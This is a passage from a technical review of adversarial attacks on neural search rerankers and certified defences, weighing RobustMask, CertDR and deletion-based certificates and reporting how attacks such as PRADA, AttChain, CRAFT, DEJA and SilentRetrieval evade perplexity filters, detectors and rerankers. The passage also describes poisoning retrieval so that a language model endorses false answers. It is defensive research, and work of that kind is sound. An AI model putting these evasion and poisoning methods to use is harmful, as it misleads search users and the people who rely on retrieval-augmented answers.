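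The procedure also compares estimated scores directly, without the margin for sampling error that CertDR, RanMASK and Levine and Feizi's method all include. As printed, the algorithm raises the number of edits until the test fails and then returns the number that failed, so it would return one for a list that passes only with zero edits.

A stricter calculation gives an estimate of how many certificates are possible. For passages of 58 words with 90% hidden, $\beta$ set to 1 and 1,000 copies per document, the required margin is 0.086, as in CertDR. A certificate against one edit then needs a gap of 0.19 between ranks $K$ and $K+1$. By the same argument as for CertDR, at most five of the 99 possible values of $K$ can meet this requirement. Five edits need a gap of 0.52, which at most one value of $K$ can meet. Twenty edits need a gap of more than 1, which no list can have. For 58% of lists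 to be safe at $K=10$ against even one edit, most of them would need one of their widest gaps between ranks 10 and 11, which seems unlikely.

Counting votes might work better than averaging scores. RobustMask trains its model to compare two documents and mentions voting in its overview, but its certificate uses average scores. The defender could instead count the masked copies in which the document at rank $K$ beats a lower one, so that a small but consistent lead in score could win nearly every vote. An attack can change at most a share $\Delta$ of the votes, so the higher document keeps its majority if its share of wins exceeds $0.5+\Delta$. With 90% masking and a unanimous vote, this would cover up to six word substitutions in a 58-word passage, before allowing for sampling error. The search engine would also have to rank by votes, and would need a rule for cases in which A beats B, B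 beats C and C beats A.

Even voting could not support the claim about 30% of the content. In a 58-word passage, 30% is 17 words, which gives a $\Delta$ of 0.89 at 90% masking. $\Delta$ falls below one half only if each copy leaves only one word unmasked.

RobustMask's rate would be hard to compare with CertDR's even if both were sound. CertDR's 9.5% covers an unlimited number of swaps from one dictionary, while RobustMask aims to cover a limited number of changes to any words, so a list could easily pass one test and fail the other.

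### Why one inserted word defeats the count

$\Delta$ rests on the assumption that the attacker replaces words and leaves the rest in place. The number of edits $R$ is the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two texts differ. Changing "cheap flights to Rome" to "cheap flights to Paris" gives a distance of 1. Adding "book" to the front of the original moves every word one place, so the first four positions all differ and the fifth has no counterpart.

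RobustMask's experiments include attacks that insert text. The experiments keep the passage length constant by adding the new words at the front and cutting the same amount from the end. The Hamming distance is then defined, but it is usually large, because even three words added to the front of a 58-word passage shift the rest and change nearly all 58 positions. A certificate for a few substitutions therefore doesn't cover these attacks, and any protection against them is empirical.

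Splitting one word into two, as in "week end", causes the same shift. If the defender masked word pieces instead of whole words, a synonym swap could also cause it, because BERT may split the new word into more pieces than the old one.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, point out that a single inserted word voids any certificate based on substitutions. For text classifiers, they extend a method introduced in *RS-Del* (2023) and delete random words instead of masking them. If the inserted "book" is among the deleted words, the shift disappears and the result is an ordinary shortened copy of "cheap flights to Rome". Masking would leave a symbol where "book" had been.

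The certificate then counts insertions, deletions and substitutions together. If each word has probability $p$ of deletion and the leading label is ahead of the next by a share $m$ of the copies, the label is safe against $r$ edits as long as

$$p^{\,r}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{m}{2}.$$

With $p=0.9$ and a lead of 0.9, the right side is 0.55. Since $0.9^5$ is 0.59 and $0.9^6$ is 0.53, the certificate covers five edits of any kind.

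Huang and colleagues' method covers more kinds of edit than RanMASK, yet on four of five text collections it was more accurate and certified a larger set of altered texts. It correctly classified 92.1% of articles from satirical and genuine news outlets and certified a median of eight edits, compared with 90.1% and seven substitutions for RanMASK. On short news items, RanMASK was slightly more accurate, perhaps because masking preserves the length of the text. Deletion was also about three times as fast as masking, because it shortens the input to the network, whereas a masked copy is as long as the original.

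These experiments cover only text classification, and a ranking version would need its own proof and tests. Deletion still looks like a better basis than masking for certifying a reranker, because inserting text is one of the easiest ways to promote a page.

### What masking costs on clean documents

RobustMask's table of clean results shows very small losses.

| Reranker | MRR@10, MS MARCO | MRR@10, TREC DL 2019 | nDCG@10, TREC DL 2019 |
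|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 0.343 | 0.857 | 0.712 |
| Trained with 30% masked | 0.340 | 0.845 | 0.717 |
| Trained with 60% masked | 0.341 | 0.836 | 0.715 |

These figures probably measure a model trained on masked passages and tested on whole ones, not the smoothed reranker. The paper attributes the small losses to this mismatch between training and testing. It also says that running the averaged ranker on all the MS MARCO queries would have taken too long, so it tested different masking rates and numbers of copies only on TREC DL 2019. If so, the figures show only the loss from training, and ranking by masked copies would add to it.

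It also affects the comparison with CertDR, whose MRR@10 on the same passages was 0.319. If that figure comes from averaging over noised copies, as CertDR requires, the table compares an unsmoothed model with a smoothed one.

The paper plots the smoothed version's results at several masking rates and describes the decline as minor in most cases. Masking 20% of the words lowered MRR@10 less than other rates, and varying the number of copies between 50, 100 and 200 made little difference. The discussion gives no figure for 90%, the rate at which certificates against several edits first become possible.

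The loss would probably be larger at that rate. Suppose a query has two important words and each occurs once in a 58-word passage. Both are visible in 50% of copies when the defender hides 30% of the words, in 15% of copies at 60%, and in fewer than 1% at 90%. A cross-encoder's advantage comes from processing words together, and at 90% these two would almost never appear in the same copy.

How much this matters depends on the task, as RanMASK's results show. On AG News, where the model sorts news items by topic, raising the share of hidden words from 40% to 90% lowered accuracy from 96.2% to 91.1% and raised the median certificate from one word to five. On SST2, which consists of sentences from film reviews, accuracy was 92.4% with 30% of words hidden and 49.6% with 90% hidden, no better than chance. Zeng and colleagues explain that a sentence's sentiment may depend on one word such as "love",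 while a news item contains many words that reveal its topic. Relevance to a query could resemble either case. A passage about a general subject has many useful words, but a passage that answers a question about a date may have only one.

*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) also found that RanMASK lost more accuracy than other defences and needed a carefully chosen masking rate. Huang and colleagues measured smaller losses. Deletion lost between 0.2 and 5.2 points on some collections, and masking lost somewhat more on film reviews, where RanMASK fell from 93.5% to 86.9%.

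RobustMask needs less computation than CertDR, but still a lot. With 50 to 200 copies per document, a list of 100 candidates takes between 5,000 and 20,000 passes through the network. At the speed assumed for CertDR, that is roughly 3 to 11 seconds per query on one graphics card. RobustMask calls its overhead low because the model is small and the copies can run in parallel. This overhead would suit offline reranking better than live search. The certificate needs more copies than the ranking does.

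### Results against attacks

The attack experiments use TREC DL 2019. The percentages in each column fit 41 or 42 attacked documents, probably one per query. The figures are labelled defence success rates, but they appear to be attack success rates, because they are highest for undefended models and the text treats them as attack success. The results below are for the top-10 test, where an attack seems to succeed if a document from just below rank 10 overtakes the one above it.

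| Reranker | PRADA | PAT | Collision | Query stuffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no defence | 78.6% | 29.3% | 51.2% | 92.9% |
| BERT, PGD-trained | 38.1% | 31.7% | 75.6% | 73.8% |
| BERT, PAT-trained | 31.0% | 26.8% | 43.9% | 57.1% |
| RobustMask, 30% hidden | 38.1% | 12.2% | 31.7% | 64.3% |
| RobustMask, 60% hidden | 33.3% | 14.6% | 22.0% | 33.3% |
| RobustMask, 90% hidden | 23.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 11.9% |

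PRADA is the only one of the four attacks that substitutes synonyms. PAT adds trigger words, query stuffing adds the query's own words, and the collision attack adds text that the model wrongly scores as relevant. The two adversarially trained models learned from small shifts of the word vectors (PGD) and from passages made by PAT.

Against PRADA, masking 30% of the words did no better than PGD training, and masking 60% did slightly worse than PAT training. PRADA had its lowest success rate against the model with 90% masking, where it succeeded on 10 of 42 documents, compared with 13 of 42 against the PAT-trained model. That difference could be due to chance alone.

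RobustMask did better in the corresponding test at rank 20. PRADA succeeded on 85.7% of documents without a defence, 64.3% with PGD training and 50.0% with PAT training. With RobustMask's three masking rates, it succeeded on 28.6%, 23.8% and 21.4%. PGD training's figure is 26 points worse than in the top-10 test, which shows how much results can vary with so few documents. The paper's introduction gives a PRADA success rate of 16.7% against RobustMask, but this number appears in neither table.

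The evidence that masking helps is stronger for inserted text, which the certificate doesn't cover. At 90% masking, query stuffing succeeded on 5 documents instead of 39. This is plausibly because a copy with six visible words rarely includes more than one or two of the stuffed words, so the reranker seldom gets the whole query in a single copy. The same masking would also hide a genuine answer, so the missing clean score at 90% is an important gap.

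The experiments with BGE, a dense retriever, are an extreme case of this problem. With 90% of the words hidden, all four attacks failed every time in the top-10 test. The attacks would also fail if the model could no longer tell the documents apart by their content. The paper doesn't rule this out, because it reports no clean score for the masked BGE.

In Tamber and colleagues' experiments, neither PGD training nor training on inserted text gave much protection against word swaps suggested by a language model. Here, PGD training halved PRADA's success rate in the top-10 test, and PAT training reduced it further, even though PAT inserts text rather than swapping words. PRADA may be easier to resist because its search is short and its synonym list is restricted. PGD training also lowered the ordinary BERT reranker's MRR@10 on clean TREC DL 2019 queries from 0.871 to 0.826, and collision attacks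 succeeded more often against the PGD-trained model than against the undefended one.

A low attack success rate can also mean that random masking interfered with the attacker's search. If the search engine draws new masks for each request, the score of an unchanged document varies slightly, so an attacker who tests swaps one by one, as in PRADA, may discard good swaps or keep useless ones. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) tested this with classifiers. Random masking resisted attacks best when each prediction used a single masked copy, and became more vulnerable as the number of copies grew. The paper concludes that most of the robustness came from this interference. A certificate needs many copies to reduce the sampling error, but using many copies also gives the attacker steadier scores.

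How the copies are combined can also mislead an attack. With 5% of the words hidden, RanMASK can certify almost nothing, yet its accuracy under TextFooler, a synonym attack on classifiers, was 68.6% when it counted votes and only 13.2% when it averaged the model's raw outputs. Small edits rarely change a vote count, so the attack has no signal for choosing which words to change next. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend averaging when measuring a method's actual robustness.

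## What happens when the attacker knows the defence

A defence can look much stronger than it is when it is tested with documents made to fool the undefended reranker. Suppose changing "cheap" to "affordable" adds 0.5 to a page's score under the undefended reranker, and changing "trip" to "journey" adds 0.4. The attacker makes the first change, and a defence then teaches the reranker to ignore that swap but not the second. If the tester only ranks the old manipulated page again, the defence looks perfect. An attacker who searches again, this time against the defended reranker, finds the second swap and recovers four fifths of the gain.

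*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified. The attacker may use any knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model, which for synonym attacks means the substitution budget and the permitted synonyms. According to the paper, anyone who proposes a defence needs to attempt such an attack on it. If they later change the defence, they need a new attack that accounts for the change.

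### Replayed attacks and fresh ones

Two tests of PRADA on rerankers derived from large language models suggest how much it can matter whether the attack targets the reranker directly. *Led to Mislead* made PRADA passages for a MiniLM cross-encoder and then ranked them with RankZephyr, a listwise reranker built on a 7-billion-parameter model. On the TREC DL 2019 queries, passages from the middle of the ranking fell by 1.7 places on average, and only 23.9% of them rose. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-in-the-Chain*, aimed PRADA directly at a different reranker, distilled from ChatGPT, and 88.7% of the documents rose, by about 20 places on average.

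The two tests also differ in text length and starting rank, so replaying old passages can't explain the whole gap. It probably explains a good part of it, because PRADA keeps a swap only if it improves the rank on the engine under attack, and swaps chosen for one engine may be useless on another.

Inserted text transfers much better than substituted words. CRAFT, the new attack in *Led to Mislead*, uses a trained language model to add a sentence to the passage. In the same RankZephyr test, 41.1% of its passages reached the top ten, compared with 0.7% of PRADA's. Replay is therefore an especially weak test of a defence against synonym substitution.

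How a study combines its attacks matters as well. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* suggests running many attacks and counting the best one for each input. Write $s(a,d)=1$ if attack $a$ succeeds on document $d$, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ documents, the success rate should then be

$$\frac1n\sum_d\max_a s(a,d)\quad\text{instead of}\quad\max_a\frac1n\sum_d s(a,d).$$

With 90% of the words hidden, the four attacks in RobustMask's top-10 test succeeded on 23.8%, 9.8%, 9.8% and 11.9% of documents. An attacker who tries all four on each document would succeed on at least 23.8% of documents, and on about 55% if no two attacks work on the same document. The separate percentages don't show where in that range the true rate falls.

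### What each defence would have to withstand

The attacker should run a new search against the retrained reranker, using synonyms from other sources and a larger budget than the training allowed.

The PIAT test used PRADA's synonyms and the same budget as in training, but the paper does not report whether the attack made new passages for each trained model. When passages made to attack BERT were ranked with BM25 instead, more than a third of the attack's successes disappeared, even without a defence. If the PIAT model was also tested on passages made for the standard BERT reranker, part of the drop to 36.1% came from using passages made for a different model.

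Tamber and colleagues came closer to an adaptive test. They ran their searches on each trained model, so the attacker could exploit any weaknesses left after training. They also tried longer searches, but they did not design one around the training penalty.

Against a filter, an adaptive attacker includes the detector's score in the search. If $g(d')$ is that score and the engine discards documents that score $\tau$ or more, the attacker looks for

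$$\max_{d'\in\mathbb{B}(d,\epsilon)} f(q,d')\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(d')<\tau.$$

An attacker who must both raise a passage's rank and pass the filter may still have many versions to choose from. A 58-word passage has 3.9 million versions within a three-word budget. If only one in 100,000 met both conditions, about 39 would work, though the attacker would have to find them.

Chen and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the defence. All three of their attacks were designed to fool the reranker, and two were also designed to keep the text fluent, but none used the detectors' scores. RoBERTa's 99.8% accuracy on PRADA passages is therefore little evidence of how well it would detect an attacker who first checks each edit with a similar classifier.

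To attack a smoothed ranker, the attacker has to raise the average score $\bar f(q,d')$ over many random copies, and the score of a single copy is a poor guide to that average. Suppose a useful swap raises the average by 0.01, while the scores of individual copies have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the attacker compares averages of 100 copies before and after the swap, the error in the comparison has a standard deviation of 0.014, so the improvement is easy to miss. With 1,000 copies, this falls to about 0.0045, and the improvement can usually be detected. An attacker with a substitute model can compute these averages without querying the search engine, however few copies the search engine itself uses.

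The four attacks in RobustMask's tests make no allowance for masking.

On a certified list, CertDR's proof covers every attacker who makes only swaps from the defender's dictionary, so those swaps need no adaptive test. Adaptive tests should concentrate on what the proof leaves out, including words outside the dictionary and lists without a certificate, which were 97% of BERT's document lists at $K=10$.

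One outside word voids the guarantee if its perturbation set shares no words with that of the word it replaces. The overlap is then 0, which makes the product of the overlaps 0 and $o_d=1$, so the formula allows any rise in score. The actual rise might be tiny, but only an experiment could show that. Wu and colleagues tested CertDR with PRADA, which does not account for smoothing and takes its synonyms from the same kind of word vectors as SAFER's clusters. That test gives little idea of how CertDR would perform against words from other sources.

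### A measured case from retrieval

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) tested the same attack with and without knowledge of the defence, on a system that retrieves passages for a language model to answer from. For each of 3,452 questions from Natural Questions, the attack edited an already relevant passage, added a sentence containing a false answer, and put the resulting document into a collection of 361,000 passages. The attack counted as a hit if that document appeared in the top ten.

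The original attack targets the dense retriever, the first stage of search. The defence adds a small MiniLM cross-encoder to rerank the results. The adaptive attacker also uses the score of a cross-encoder from the same family when choosing edits. In the last row of the table, the first stage also includes BM25.

| Defence | Hit rate, original attack | Hit rate, adaptive attack | Minutes per document, adaptive attack |
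|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | – | – |
| Cross-encoder | 73.2% | 79.4% | 42 |
| BM25 and cross-encoder | 67.3% | 71.6% | 51 |

The cross-encoder cut the hit rate by 11.4 points, and the adaptive attacker regained 6.2 of them, a little over half. Preparing a document took 42 minutes instead of 15, which would do little to discourage someone with a financial motive. When the system also used BM25, the attacker regained only 4.3 of the 17.3 points lost. Qian explains that a document then has to satisfy three scoring methods at once while staying fluent.

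The false answers followed a similar pattern. Without a defence, the language model endorsed them for 57.5% of questions. The cross-encoder reduced this to 46.8%, and the adaptive attack raised it to 51.2%.

These results apply to hardened rerankers only by analogy. The attack was built for retrieval, and the cross-encoder in the test had not been trained to resist manipulation. The attacker also knew which family of cross-encoder the defender used. Larger rerankers reduced the original attack's hit rate further, to 68.4% with monoT5, but Qian did not run the adaptive attack against them.

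The same study measures how hard it is for an attacker to get past a perplexity filter. The attack's search penalises text with a perplexity above 50 and rejects any edit that pushes the text over that limit. About 5% of the clean passages have a perplexity that high. Qian checked the finished documents using separate software with the same threshold, and it flagged 8.7% of them, compared with 94.2% of the documents from a rival attack that ignores fluency.

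Tightening the threshold did not help much. With a perplexity limit of 30, the attack still had a hit rate of 76.3%. The clean passages have a mean perplexity of 28.4 and a standard deviation of 12.7, so if their values roughly follow a bell curve, the filter would discard about 45% of them in exchange for an 8-point drop in the hit rate.

Detectors trained to recognise manipulation did better, catching 31.6% to 34.2% of the manipulated documents. Human readers flagged 14.7% of the manipulated documents and 7.3% of the clean ones. With 150 documents of each kind, that difference could be due to chance.

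### Fluent text and detectors

PRADA's awkward swaps more than double a text's perplexity on average. An attacker with a language model can avoid this. In AttChain, the attack from *Attack-in-the-Chain*, GPT-3.5 edits a document over five rounds with a total budget of 25 words. Against BERT, it moved 94.9% of MS MARCO documents ranked 30 to 60 into the top ten.

PRADA reached 69.3% in the same test, far more than the 3.5% that Chen and colleagues found for passages from ranks 51 to 100. Synonym swaps are evidently more dangerous in long documents that already rank near the first page than the passage results suggest.

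In a test on the ChatGPT-derived reranker, documents altered by AttChain had an average perplexity of 38.3, compared with 43.8 for the originals and 102.8 for those altered by PRADA. The distributions for AttChain and the originals overlap heavily. Liu and colleagues conclude that a perplexity filter would discard too many unaltered documents or miss many altered ones.

Human judges also had trouble spotting AttChain's changes. On a scale where 1 means a document looks unaltered, AttChain's documents scored 0.85 and the originals 0.89. PRADA's documents scored 0.48, although they had scored 0.85 in PRADA's own paper. The 0.48 score came from full web documents, so the use of short passages cannot fully explain why studies disagree about how noticeable synonym swaps are.

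Limiting how often a writer can test a page would also be less effective against AttChain, which needed 25 requests to the reranker per document on average, compared with 218 for PRADA.

Other attacks keep the original text and insert new sentences. *EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) generates sentences that connect the document's subject to the query, without training a substitute for the reranker. It moved almost 96% of passages from ranks 51 to 100 into the top ten. CRAFT moved 44.5% in its main test, compared with 1.2% for PRADA.

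*Led to Mislead* compares the language of these attacks on MS MARCO passages. A higher acceptability score is better.

| Text | What the attacker does | Mean perplexity | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 45.1 | 0.8 |
| PRADA | Swaps words for synonyms | 118.4 | 0.5 |
| AttChain | Rewrites parts of the text | 46.5 | 0.6 |
| IDEM | Inserts a sentence | 43.7 | 0.7 |
| EMPRA | Inserts sentences | 40.0 | 0.6 |
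| CRAFT, two versions | Inserts a sentence | 42.5–44.8 | 0.7–0.8 |

PRADA is the only one of these attacks whose text has noticeably unusual perplexity. CRAFT was trained on changes in rank, without a detector, so it is not strictly an adaptive attack, but it still gets past a perplexity filter. An attacker who also optimised against the filter should do at least as well.

Acceptability separates the attacks better. AttChain and EMPRA passed an acceptability filter much less often than CRAFT did, and a spamicity filter also flagged them more often. Liu and colleagues, however, had found that spamicity filtering flagged AttChain less often than any other attack they tested. Text length may explain the disagreement. A budget of 25 words is a small part of a web document but over 40% of an average passage, so the same attack leaves much more evidence in a passage.

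Manipulated text can even have a lower average perplexity than clean text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) presents DEJA, which writes whole documents that lead a question-answering system to give vague, unhelpful answers. On Natural Questions, these documents had a mean perplexity of 12.2, compared with 29.0 for clean passages.

The means exaggerate the difference. The clean passages had a standard deviation of 101.1, so a few very unpredictable ones must have pulled their average up. The AUC is a more useful measure. Here it is the chance that a random manipulated document has a higher perplexity than a random clean one. On Natural Questions it was 0.548, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, so a typical manipulated document was about as predictable as a typical clean one.

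The AUC also varied greatly between collections. It was 0.760 on HotpotQA, where Zhang and colleagues still found that any useful threshold would flag many legitimate documents. On the financial texts of FiQA it was 0.197, so a filter that discards high-perplexity text would remove mainly legitimate documents. Reversing the filter would catch more of DEJA's documents but penalise the clearest legitimate writing.

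A simpler check that filters out documents containing a copy of the question might work better against this particular attack, because each DEJA document begins with the target question. When Zhang and colleagues left the question out, the share of documents retrieved on HotpotQA fell from 98.7% to 71.0%. An attacker who did the same to evade the filter would therefore have fewer documents retrieved, though most still would be.

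Language models are not reliable detectors either. In *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning*, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write new documents containing false health information, a method they call FSAP. They also asked GPT-4o whether each document was adversarial. For the version of FSAP that works without earlier examples on the same topic, GPT-4o did not flag 82.9% of the documents for the 2020 test topics and 94.3% for the 2021 topics. On the 2021 topics, the documents outranked accurate, helpful ones about 93% of the time, averaged over four rankers including monoT5.

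Some of these documents may have passed because there was little to detect. Only 67.9% of the 2020 documents took the false position the attacker wanted. When DeepSeek wrote them instead, 97.9% passed, but only 31.1% took that position. A pass rate that counted only documents with the intended false message would measure the threat better.

### Attacks outside the substitution budget

PRADA stays within a substitution budget, apart from the faulty synonyms in its word list. AttChain limits the number of words it changes, but it borrows phrases from higher-ranked pages and can add words. In one example, it changed the cause of headaches given on a page from "overactivity" to "strain or pressure and overactivity". Neither a synonym certificate nor a count of substituted positions covers this edit.

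CRAFT, IDEM and EMPRA add text, so they fall outside the budget even though they may leave every original word intact. SilentRetrieval both changes words and adds a sentence. DEJA and FSAP have no original document from which to count changes.

These attacks make a certificate for synonym swaps less useful, although their success is not evidence against the certificate itself. An attacker who knows that synonyms will fail can add a sentence instead. On the passages in *Led to Mislead*, adding a sentence was far more effective than PRADA even with no defence in place.

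Synonym swaps remain useful to an attacker who cannot add text, for example in a fixed-length product title. They may also be harder for a search engine to notice when it compares a page with its previous version. Liu and colleagues found that PRADA's documents stayed closer in meaning to the originals than documents from the other earlier attacks they tested.
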